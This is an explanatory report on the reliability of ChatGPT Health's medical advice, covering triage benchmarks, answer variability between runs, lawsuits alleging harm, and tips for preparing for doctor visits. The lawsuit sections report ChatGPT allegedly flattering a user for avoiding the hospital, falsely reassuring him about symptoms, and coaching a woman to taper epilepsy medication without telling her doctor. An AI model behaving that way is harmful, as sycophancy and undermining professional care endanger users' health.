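If that figure held for real users, the example above would include about one missed emergency for every 5,000 people, compared with roughly 50 at the Mount Sinai rate. But the January version already scored 100% on the Mount Sinai team's textbook emergencies, so a score of 99% means little unless OpenAI's test included many patients who were still getting worse. OpenAI's launch post doesn't describe the cases.

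*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), an independent test from August, had less encouraging results, though it measured something slightly different. It gave 11 models each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. On a scale where 100 is perfect across all four, the models scored between 31 and 50 with no special instructions, and between 47 and 63 with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

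The most common problem was that the models didn't prioritize asking for information they needed, which bears directly on OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions. Even with the added instruction, only a third of their responses put asking first when more information was needed, and most of the others recommended something instead.

Hua and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 in May. A user wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT told them to sit or lie down, listed more than a dozen signs that should make them call 911, described common causes, and asked its questions at the end. The researchers think the questions should have come first, because a dizzy person may struggle to find the next step in all that text. The order is also defensible, since a person having a stroke needs the warning more than the questions.

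The test has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the models' answers. The human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee. The models also never held a full conversation, because each stage gave them only the patient's side.

The Mount Sinai team plans further work on children's care, medication safety and languages other than English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. A simpler next step would be to rerun the original cases, including the test of the crisis banner, on the version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI launched in July. The prompts, vignettes and responses are all public, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

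## Why the same question can get different answers

ChatGPT Health didn't always give the same advice to the asthma patient in the Mount Sinai study, but the researchers had deliberately varied some details of the messages. A chatbot can also give different answers to an identically worded question, and someone who asks only once won't notice.

### Chance in how the model picks words

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every word that could come next, and the software picks one partly at random. Suppose that after "The most likely cause is", the model gives "muscle" a probability of 60%, "acid" 25% and "heart" 5%. Most users would read about a strained muscle, but about one in 20 would read about their heart. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

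The most relevant measurement comes from Duke University, where Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026, *Challenges of Auditing*) took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation site. In August, they put each question to ChatGPT Health three times, in separate conversations with no records connected. They listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what the patient had written. For each pair of answers to the same question, they divided the number of items that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in either.

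This overlap averaged 65%. If two answers each name six items and share five, the overlap is 5/7, or 71%. If they share four, it is 4/8, or 50%. In a typical pair, each answer therefore had one or two items that the other lacked.

The levels of care named in the answers, from self-care to calling 911, overlapped by 73% on average. This figure is harder to interpret because one answer often names several levels, such as resting at home now and going to the emergency department if the pain gets worse. Two answers could name the same levels but emphasize different ones. A model coded the answers, so some of the differences may be coding errors. Overall, the results suggest that the answers differ moderately in content but don't regularly contradict each other.

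The sources varied far more. When GPT-5.4 searched the web in ChatGPT, two answers to the same question shared about 18% of their cited webpages.

Older chatbots' answers could vary greatly, even on exam questions. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) tested several chatbots on questions from Japan's licensing exam for dietitians, asking each question ten times. A version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave the most correct answers overall, but it answered only 10% of the questions correctly all ten times.

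A model's overall test score can stay fairly stable while its individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 three times on the same questions to test how well it supported clinical claims with exact quotations, and reported overall scores of 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) notes that two well-known studies of models on medical exams scored a single attempt and didn't report variation between runs.

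### Wording, and what the user seems to want

Rephrasing a question can also change the answer. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested several small models on the same medical questions in different wordings. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 had consistency scores of roughly 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but the least accurate, with only 33.0–43.5% of its answers correct. It often gave the same wrong answer however the researchers phrased the question.

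Those models are much weaker than the ones in ChatGPT Health. In the Macquarie team's tests of larger models, minimal wording made only a small difference. Rewording a question can also change the facts it includes, and different answers may then be reasonable. For example, one Oxford participant left out that a headache had come on suddenly.

A question can also reveal which answer the user is hoping for. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician, saw this problem in late 2025 when he graded 12 real ChatGPT conversations for The Washington Post. One user asked for a funny message telling a man with a testicular tumor why fenbendazole and ivermectin, two antiparasitic drugs, might help. ChatGPT wrote the message with jokes and advised the man to find an open-minded doctor.

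Wachter gave this answer 1 out of 10. Standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers, and he worried that a reader might choose unproven drugs instead. A newer version of ChatGPT, given the same request that November, added that there was very little evidence in humans. It still didn't mention how curable the cancer is, so Wachter would have given it only a 3.

One of the perfect 10s went to an answer about a dry cough. The user had described the symptoms, how bad they were and when they had started, and had asked for advice that was neither too anxious nor too relaxed. ChatGPT gave rough probabilities for several conditions and listed specific signs that should prompt a call to a doctor. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly refused to endorse a user's theory about the coronavirus vaccine.

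Wachter gave four of the 12 answers a 10 and four a failing grade, including one he called "terrible and scary". The average was 6.5. He graded each conversation once, so the grades show how much quality varied between cases, not between repeats of the same question. The conversations date from June 2024 to July 2025, and the newspaper's columnist picked them from a collection of 47,000, so they are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gives bad answers now. The columnist repeated one question, about suicidal feelings, and ChatGPT offered a crisis line only some of the time, much like the banner that appeared inconsistently in the Mount Sinai tests.

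Wachter doubted that someone without medical training could tell an answer that deserves a 10 from one that deserves a 2. If he is right, a user who asks twice and gets different answers may not know which to believe.

### Earlier chats, connected records and the user's plan

Two people who type the same question may get different answers because ChatGPT has different information about them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps and custom instructions, which are a user's standing directions for how it should respond. It looks for this context only when the context is likely to improve the answer. ChatGPT may list sources below its answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

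Some of this context is useful, such as an allergy the user mentioned last month. But someone who has often told ChatGPT that they worry too much about their health might get a more reassuring answer about chest pain than a new user would. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs.

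Users can avoid these effects by starting a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized". This setting also turns off plugins, including Health, so ChatGPT would presumably answer without the user's medical records.

The answer can also depend on which accounts a user has connected, whether ChatGPT uses them, and whether ChatGPT Health activates. The Duke team selected ChatGPT Health by hand for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a child may get an ordinary ChatGPT answer.

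The user's plan matters too, because it determines which models are available. In April, the Duke team compared GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for everyone, with GPT-5.4, which only paying subscribers could use. The table shows the averages for answers in ordinary ChatGPT.

| Feature of the answers | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.4 with extended thinking and web search |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 377 | 451 |
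| US school grade needed to read them | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| Share that asked for more information | 76% | 52% |
| Levels of care named | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Conditions, tests, treatments and referrals added | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Subscribers who chose GPT-5.4 got longer answers that were harder to read and less likely to include questions about missing facts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether these answers were worse. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the newer ones may differ in other ways. According to OpenAI, GPT-6, for example, can start answering before it finishes reasoning and add findings later. A user who stops reading early could get different advice from one who waits.

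Most researchers test models through OpenAI's interface for developers instead of the app, which is another source of variation. The medical content of GPT-5.3's answers overlapped by 61% between that interface and ChatGPT Health, compared with an average of 66% when questions were repeated within the same one. This gap is small, but the app's answers were about 100 words longer and included requests for more information much more often.

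### A columnist's heart grade, from F to B

The best-known example of inconsistency comes from Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post columnist who had asked Wachter to grade the conversations. In January 2026, Fowler gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for "simple scores for heart health and longevity" and got an F, according to his column *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

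When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a blunt reading of data from the watch alone and suggested connecting his medical records. He connected them, asked for an A–F score for his cardiovascular health over the decade, and got a D. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* quotes a longer version of the request, which also asked for component scores and an evaluation of his longevity. Fowler had changed both the data and the wording, so either could explain the better grade. But when he asked the same question repeatedly, the grade still varied between F and B.

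Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F grade, saying his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" and said the product was not ready to give any medical advice.

Topol criticized ChatGPT partly for how it used the data. It relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that these estimates can run low by an average of 13%. Fowler's resting heart rate readings also jumped whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT treated such changes as real. Errors like these could push every grade in the same direction, so a more consistent chatbot might have given him an F each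 time.

Across conversations, ChatGPT failed to retain Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes didn't use blood tests it had access to. These lapses may also have caused the swings. Topol called this randomness "totally unacceptable" because it could frighten healthy people or reassure unhealthy ones.

OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that the company was working to make responses more stable before a wider release. This could explain why ChatGPT sometimes ignored the blood tests, but a slight difference in weighting shouldn't turn an F into a B. OpenAI's July launch post gives no figures on how stable the answers had become. The Duke test came after the launch but used no connected records, so it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the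 problem.

Fowler's test involved one person and an unusual question. Medicine has no standard for giving a heart a letter grade, so a doctor would have to make up a scale. ChatGPT Health would probably vary less on a question with a definite answer. Still, most people would take an F for heart health seriously, and ChatGPT could have declined to give a grade, as it declined to tell Fowler how long he would live. Anthropic's Claude also varied, giving him grades between C and B−, and Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots.

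A single impressive answer is just as hard to generalize from. MedCity News contrasts Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Gleason's daughter has a rare autoimmune disease, and a clinical trial had turned her down because she also had ulcerative colitis. Given her records, ChatGPT Health suggested that she had a different form of colitis, which would not exclude her. The article doesn't report whether the trial's doctors agreed, and it's unclear whether ChatGPT Health would have made the same suggestion on a second try.

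### Asking two chatbots

In *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, Perrone (2026) compares Wachter's habit of checking ChatGPT against Gemini to getting a second opinion from another doctor. Agreement between the two chatbots is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

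- Both are right: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.
- Both are wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.
- They agree: 64% + 4% = 68% of the time.
- When they agree, they are right: 64 ÷ 68 ≈ 94% of the time.

Agreement would then raise a user's confidence from 80% to 94%, which is a real improvement. The benefit shrinks as the errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
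|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Half of each chatbot's errors are shared | 10% | 80% | 88% |
| All errors are shared | 20% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the second chatbot adds nothing. Its agreement would still feel reassuring, and the user would get it every time.

Real chatbots share some errors. Claude graded Fowler's heart less harshly than ChatGPT did, but it relied on the same weak VO2 max estimate. In the Macquarie retest, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically gave the asthma patient much the same advice, which the graders scored as not urgent enough. Neither example shows how often chatbots share errors, but both suggest that 94% is too optimistic.

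Two chatbots can also both be wrong because the user gives them the same incomplete information. If each is wrong 80% of the time, as models were with limited early information in the Mass General Brigham study, both must be wrong in at least 60% of cases, however different their training. They might name different wrong conditions, and the disagreement would at least be a sign to the user that something was missing.

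Disagreement between two chatbots is therefore often more useful than agreement. On a yes-or-no question, it means one of them is wrong, though the user can't tell which. If one answer is to go to the emergency department and the other is to wait, the safer choice is to go or to call a doctor. Asking the same chatbot twice can also reveal an unstable answer, but getting the same answer both times is weak evidence that it is right, as Gemma 2's consistent mistakes show.

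### How often doctors disagree

Doctors also give different answers to the same question. In the psychiatric triage study, any two clinicians chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time. The Mount Sinai physicians agreed much more closely, but they were using the same guidelines. A patient who sees two doctors about an unclear problem can expect them to differ fairly often.

The 63% figure can't be compared directly with the Duke team's 73%, because the clinicians each had to choose one level of care, whereas the Duke team measured how much two lists of levels overlapped. Disagreement between two doctors is also more like disagreement between two different chatbots than like one chatbot giving two different answers. A closer comparison would be how often a single doctor changes their mind about the same written case, which neither study measured.

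Patients also have more ways to resolve a disagreement between doctors than one between chatbot answers. They can ask each doctor what the advice was based on, and a doctor can examine them again or order a test. A chatbot will also explain its answer if asked, but as Fowler's blood tests show, the explanation can sound complete even when the model has left out a result that was in the record.

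## Reported harm from false reassurance and false alarms

False reassurance from a chatbot can keep someone with a serious condition at home while they get worse. A false alarm can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary appointments and tests. The most detailed accounts of harm come from lawsuits against OpenAI, so they give the plaintiffs' side, and most concern false reassurance.

### Scott Winters and the clots in his lungs

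Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, the day before the wide release of ChatGPT Health. He filed the case in San Francisco County Superior Court, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The events in the lawsuit took place in June and July 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed. Winters was using ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI retired in February 2026.

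Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) reproduces many of his conversations with ChatGPT, so what ChatGPT wrote is easier to verify than what effect it had. However, his lawyers chose which messages to quote.

Winters had spent about two years seeing doctors who, he felt, dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he was finally diagnosed with chronic prostatitis and an overgrowth of bacteria in the small intestine. He began using ChatGPT that June, at first mostly for geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, it listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was allegedly writing dosing schedules for his supplements. His lawyers say the reminders to see a professional became rarer as he used it more, and eventually stopped.

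On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to abandon a sermon. Church staff called emergency medical personnel, who examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his nervous system was recalibrating and settled on a diagnosis of dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. Winters took leave and spent most of the next few weeks in a recliner.

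On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and had to crawl to the bathroom. From the floor, he sent ChatGPT a photo showing how far away his chair was. It explained how to scoot back to it, according to Tech Justice Law, but didn't tell him to get medical help. Later that month, it allegedly approved his taking two antidepressants together, with little warning about side effects. One of them, nortriptyline, can cause dizziness when a person stands up.

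When Winters wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". It also allegedly told him that he would need at least eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious, and that resting carefully in the recliner was protecting his future. If so, ChatGPT raised a false alarm about ordinary movement and gave false reassurance about symptoms that called for a doctor.

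Hours before the emergency, Winters mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". A tender groin can be a sign of a clot in a deep vein, which can break off and travel to the lungs. On the morning of 13 July he called 911 with chest pain, vomiting and shortness of breath. Doctors found massive clots in both lungs, a condition called pulmonary embolism. One doctor wrote in his notes that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

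According to the complaint, the doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because Winters was moving too little, and they thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If the clots formed only after weeks in the recliner, ChatGPT's advice to stay there may have helped cause them. If he already had small clots in early June, the advice can't have caused those, and the main harm was a delay of about five weeks in finding them. In that case, the emergency crew that examined him on 8 June missed them too.

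It's also hard to know what Winters would have done without ChatGPT. Relatives were urging him to get care, and his wife is a registered nurse. He resisted all of them, so he might have stayed at home anyway, especially after years of feeling that doctors dismissed him. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT is the reason he resisted. On 14 July, the day after the embolism, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to skip the rehabilitation program his doctors had recommended and described his wife's insistence as "pressure".

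The case is somewhat relevant to ChatGPT Health, although it didn't involve that product. Winters had uploaded X-rays and laboratory results by hand, and ChatGPT's memory held details of his health, family and faith. ChatGPT therefore had far more context than a single question provides, but it still allegedly settled on the wrong diagnosis. Some of that context may have made things worse, because ChatGPT began to put its medical advice in religious language that Winters found persuasive.

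### What Winters wants and how OpenAI replied

Winters is asking for a jury trial and damages. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to do the following, among other things:

- end a conversation automatically when the user needs immediate medical help;
- refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment in a way that users can't get around;
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete training data that came from people's use of it;
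- warn users that ChatGPT can create dependence and give dangerous medical advice;
- pause its health products for consumers, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors find them safe.

The first two orders could prevent some good answers as well as bad ones. Before the conversation ends, someone describing a stroke needs to be told to call an ambulance. And if ChatGPT refused to discuss diagnosis at all, it couldn't tell a man with a tender groin that he might have a clot. The request for an audit is easier to defend, since the public has only OpenAI's claims about how well its newest models handle emergencies.

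OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. Like Ashley Alexander at the July briefing, he objected to treating chatbots as "the whole story", according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report. The company also pointed to its terms of service, which rule out diagnosis and treatment, and said that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs professional care (eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*).

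Winters' lawyers argue that the product's defects were a "substantial factor" in his injury, which allows for other causes, so the "whole story" reply doesn't really address their claim.

OpenAI's terms of service are a better defense, but the two sides may disagree about what the terms were at the time. On 29 October 2025, more than three months after the embolism, OpenAI first told users not to seek personalized medical advice without a licensed professional, according to Tech Justice Law. Before that, the lawyers say, its policy barred people only from using ChatGPT to give such advice to others. They describe the warning on the product as a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

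OpenAI's point about newer models is plausible, and the complaint is weakest on ChatGPT Health. Winters' lawyers describe the product as built on GPT-4o's architecture, but the July version launched with much newer models. They also misread the Mount Sinai study by applying its term "inverted" to advice about going to the emergency room. The study used the term to describe when the suicide crisis banner appeared.

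Before Winters fell ill, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable and flattering, ARY News reported. The messages praising Winters for staying at home date from June. If they are genuine, withdrawing the update didn't solve the problem for him.

### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, which she had taken for several years to prevent seizures. Her family's lawsuit became public in late October, and WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) describes the main allegations. After learning that her employer was eliminating her job, Wan feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose.

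ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, and later sped it up. Her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). When she had seizures and other symptoms during this period, ChatGPT allegedly told her they were part of her recovery. At one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

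Doctors called the taper unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Before setting any schedule, a doctor would have to decide whether someone with severe epilepsy should stop the drug at all, and whether another drug should replace it. Her trouble with memory and speech may have been a good reason to ask about stopping, but ChatGPT allegedly helped her avoid consulting a doctor.

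The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a term for deaths in people with epilepsy that have no other clear explanation. People who take their medication also die this way, so the finding doesn't prove that the taper killed her. But frequent seizures raise the risk, so the finding is consistent with the family's claim, which is only that the taper contributed to her death. As of 28 October, no court had tested that claim.

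Unlike Winters, Wan already had a plan and wanted help with it. ChatGPT also gave her some good advice. She raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times in her ChatGPT logs, WPXI reported, citing The New York Times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually didn't.

Asking a model each test question once can't capture this kind of use. Suppose a chatbot gives safe advice 99% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. Over 158 questions, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁸, or about 80%. One bad answer among 157 good ones might do little harm to someone with an open mind, but it could matter a lot to someone who is afraid of losing her livelihood and hoping for permission to continue. In practice, the answers aren't independent, because each one depends on the earlier conversation and may continue in the same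 direction.

News reports of the lawsuit refer simply to ChatGPT. When Wan died, ChatGPT Health was available only to a small test group, and WPXI does not indicate that she used it.

### The overdose case and the Iowa lawsuit

Earlier, in May 2026, the family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, sued OpenAI and Altman in the same San Francisco court over his fatal drug overdose. The family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, an herbal product, on the day he died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). ChatGPT noted that his combination, which also included alcohol, was unsafe, but allegedly didn't warn that it could kill him. The family also wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health (eMarketer's *New OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny*). An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation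 heartbreaking and said the company was continuously working on ChatGPT's safety.

On 14 October, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, and seven other states filed their own lawsuits. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). But the case is mainly about children. Bird argues that OpenAI failed to properly warn people, especially minors, or restrict how they use ChatGPT.

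The Iowa petition cites the overdose lawsuit, as reported in Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, so a count of medical harm cases should include that death only once. In its published reply, OpenAI discussed its protections for young users and its willingness to work with states on industry-wide rules. In the statements Levy quotes, the company didn't address the allegation about medical advice.

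### Why false alarms rarely lead to lawsuits

People who spend a week worrying about a disease they don't have, or pay for an unnecessary scan, have little to gain from suing, so the reported examples of false alarms are mostly anecdotes. They include the F that Geoffrey Fowler received for heart health and the dental patients who feared they needed a lot of work.

The harm from needless tests can still add up, because one test can lead to others. Suppose 1,000 people without a certain disease are tested for it on a chatbot's advice, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Fifty of them will get an abnormal result and may need further tests, perhaps including a biopsy, which has its own risks. The other 950 will have spent time and money to learn that they don't have the disease, although some may think it was worth it.

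A false alarm about a treatment can cause the same harm as false reassurance. If Sina Bari's patient had believed the 45% figure and refused the drug, the condition it was meant to treat might have got worse.

### How often this happens

Lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because they start with someone who has suffered serious harm and has a lawyer willing to take the case. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so some will become seriously ill soon afterwards whatever it tells them. If one in 1,000 of them had a dangerous blood clot each year, about 5,800 would have one in a given week. The timing alone wouldn't prove that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. The Winters and Wan cases are more serious because the logs show what ChatGPT wrote while the symptoms were getting worse.

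A small number of lawsuits doesn't mean harm is rare, either, because patients and their relatives may never connect a delay in care to a chatbot.

People whom ChatGPT helped have no reason to sue. For example, someone who goes to the emergency room because ChatGPT flagged a possible clot may recover. Favorable stories are also hard to verify, such as Amy Gleason's account of the suggestion that might get her daughter into a clinical trial.

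Evidence of benefit could nevertheless matter in the Winters case. Under California law, as his lawyers describe it, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test requires some idea of how many people the product helps. When announcing the Iowa lawsuit, according to Opsahl, Bird quoted Altman's argument that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what the technology offers. Judging that trade-off also requires some idea of how many people benefit, which a few terrible cases cannot provide.

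A proper count of harm would need to include everyone who used the chatbot, what happened to them, and how similar people fared without it. US manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. However, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration are considering whether generative AI tools for mental health count as devices, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, but that category is narrower than health chatbots in general.

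OpenAI may be better placed than any regulator to produce such a count. If users agreed, it could compare ChatGPT Health's answers about a symptom with the diagnosis later entered in their connected records. This would miss people who never saw a doctor or who died before their records were updated, but it would include people the chatbot had helped as well as those it had harmed.

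## Using an AI explanation to prepare for a doctor's visit

Doctors who like ChatGPT Health and those who distrust it give patients much the same practical advice. They suggest asking the chatbot what a result means and what to raise at the appointment, giving it the relevant facts, checking its answer against the original record, and not using it in an emergency. No trial seems to have tested all of this advice together, but studies of how chatbots fail support most of it. The advice works less well for people who have no doctor to see.

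### What to ask and what to include

In Primorske novice, Sakalić advises readers to include their age, sex, chronic conditions and exact values when they ask a chatbot to explain their test results. Thousands of different patients could ask "Is this bad?", so the answer will be vague. For example, by the World Health Organization's cut-offs, a hemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per deciliter indicates mild anemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant.

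Patients should also list their medications, which some of Jordan Dale's patients at Houston Methodist had forgotten to do. Dale told Benton that doctors are "very prescriptive" about how they ask about symptoms, and a patient typing freely has no routine like that to follow. A connected record can supply some of the facts, but ChatGPT may not use it, so typing the important ones anyway is safer.

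Sakalić also recommends replacing "What should I do?" with "Which questions should I ask my doctor?", so that patients arrive better prepared and professionals make the decision. The Oxford experiment suggests another reason to ask for questions, since participants did only slightly better than chance at picking the right conditions from the chatbot's suggestions, which made a list of possible diseases of limited use to them. Questions are also less risky, because a pointless one takes half a minute of the doctor's time, while a wrong diagnosis can keep someone from seeking care.

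Naheed Ali, the Miami physician, says patients should also ask for a range of possible causes, the warning signs that mean they should seek medical care, and the sources (Tanatarova). Patients can do this and still follow Sakalić's advice if they ask what might cause a result, not which cause is theirs. Stopping there takes some discipline, particularly if one possible cause is cancer.

OpenNotes, a research program on sharing medical notes with patients, describes a routine from experts at Beth Israel Deaconess in its guide *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)*. Patients copy their notes into the chatbot without identifying details, add how they are doing now, and ask for a summary, then for three questions to put to their doctor.

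The guide also suggests telling the chatbot to act as a doctor and interview the patient. Adam Rodman, the Harvard physician, thinks this may make a model collect information more like a physician, according to Scientific American. OpenNotes cites only one early study of role-playing prompts. Google's SymptomAI trial provides better support, because the chatbots that interviewed people were clearly more accurate than the one that let them lead the conversation. But Google's researchers built those interviews into the chatbots, and a one-line request from a patient may work less well.

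Patients need the original document to check that the chatbot used the right number, unit and date. Slovenians can find theirs in zVEM, the national portal for test results, referrals and prescriptions. zVEM does not provide plain-language explanations, but Sakalić argues that it makes sense to look for one only with the official document at hand.

These steps conflict somewhat with the advice on privacy. Tanatarova advises against uploading sensitive test results, but the chatbot needs exact values to give a useful answer. In an ordinary chat, typing the values without a name or record number is a reasonable compromise. This doesn't work for someone who has connected a hospital account, because their whole record is then linked to their ChatGPT account.

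### An example: a slightly high HbA1c

Suppose a 46-year-old American woman opens her patient portal before her doctor has called and finds that her HbA1c is slightly high. This test measures how much of her hemoglobin has sugar attached, which reflects her average blood sugar over the past two or three months.

She could write: "I'm a 46-year-old woman. My HbA1c last week was 5.8%, and a year ago it was 5.4%. I have asthma and took prednisone tablets for two weeks last month. My ferritin was low in the spring. What does this test measure, what could have affected my result, and what should I ask my doctor?" This is better than "My HbA1c is high, do I have diabetes?", which leaves out the number and asks for a diagnosis.

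| Detail she adds | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact value, 5.8% | US doctors usually call 5.7–6.4% prediabetes and 6.5% or more diabetes |
| Last year's 5.4% | It suggests a rise, though part of a small change can be measurement error |
| Prednisone | Steroid tablets can raise blood sugar |
| Low ferritin | Iron deficiency can raise HbA1c even when blood sugar hasn't changed |

A useful answer would explain the test and that 5.8% is just inside the prediabetes range and well below the diabetes range. It would mention that the steroids and the low iron might each have raised the number, but that nobody can tell from this result alone by how much. It would tell her that such a result isn't normally urgent, but that she should call sooner if she becomes very thirsty, urinates much more than usual or loses weight without trying.

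An answer that only told her she had prediabetes and should cut out sugar might be right, but it would omit the most important question for her doctor to settle, which is whether the number reflects her usual blood sugar.

British laboratories, and many others in Europe, report HbA1c in millimoles per mole, which is roughly (percentage − 2.15) × 10.93. Her 5.8% would appear as 40. British doctors generally treat results from 42 to 47 as a sign of higher diabetes risk, so they would call hers normal. A chatbot using American cut-offs could therefore tell a British patient with the same result that she has prediabetes.

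She would take both years' laboratory reports to the appointment and a medication list that includes the finished course of prednisone. She would also bring two or three questions, such as whether to repeat the test later or use a different one because of her low iron. *How to use AI to prepare for a doctor's visit* (2026) gives similar advice from experts at the University of Rochester, who recommend AI for organizing questions and explaining unfamiliar terms. They tell patients to ask their care team what a result means for them personally.

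Until then, she shouldn't change any treatment based on the chat. Ali warns people never to stop, change or double a medication without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor, and the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's epilepsy drug describes what can happen when someone does.

### Symptoms that call for emergency care

Robert Wachter and others advise people to skip the chatbot and get immediate care for symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache, according to Perrone. Other well-known emergencies include:

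- a drooping face, weakness on one side or slurred speech, which can mean a stroke;
- swelling of the face or throat with trouble breathing;
- heavy bleeding that won't stop;
- a seizure in someone who has never had one, or fainting without waking up quickly.

The emergency number is 911 in the United States and 112 across the European Union. Americans thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.

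ChatGPT Health would probably have given the right advice about many of these, since in the Mount Sinai tests it sent every patient with a textbook emergency to the emergency department. But typing takes time, and a person having a stroke may not be able to do it. People can also use a short list without knowing what is wrong with them. The asthma patient in the Mount Sinai tests had been wheezing for 12 hours. If that counts as shortness of breath, a patient following the list would have gone to the emergency department, while ChatGPT Health mostly advised waiting.

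The list would have missed the young patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, whose symptoms were thirst, nausea and frequent urination. It might also have done little for Scott Winters until his last morning at home, because he was mainly dizzy before that. And it would send many people with migraines in for care. A list this simple works best as a minimum, so someone with an unlisted symptom that is quickly getting worse still needs to call a doctor or nurse.

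Sakalić titles one step "check whether it's an emergency", but the text below it advises skipping AI for important diagnostic and screening tests, which is a different matter. A patient with a worrying scan should phone the doctor who ordered it, while one with chest pain needs an ambulance.

### In the consulting room

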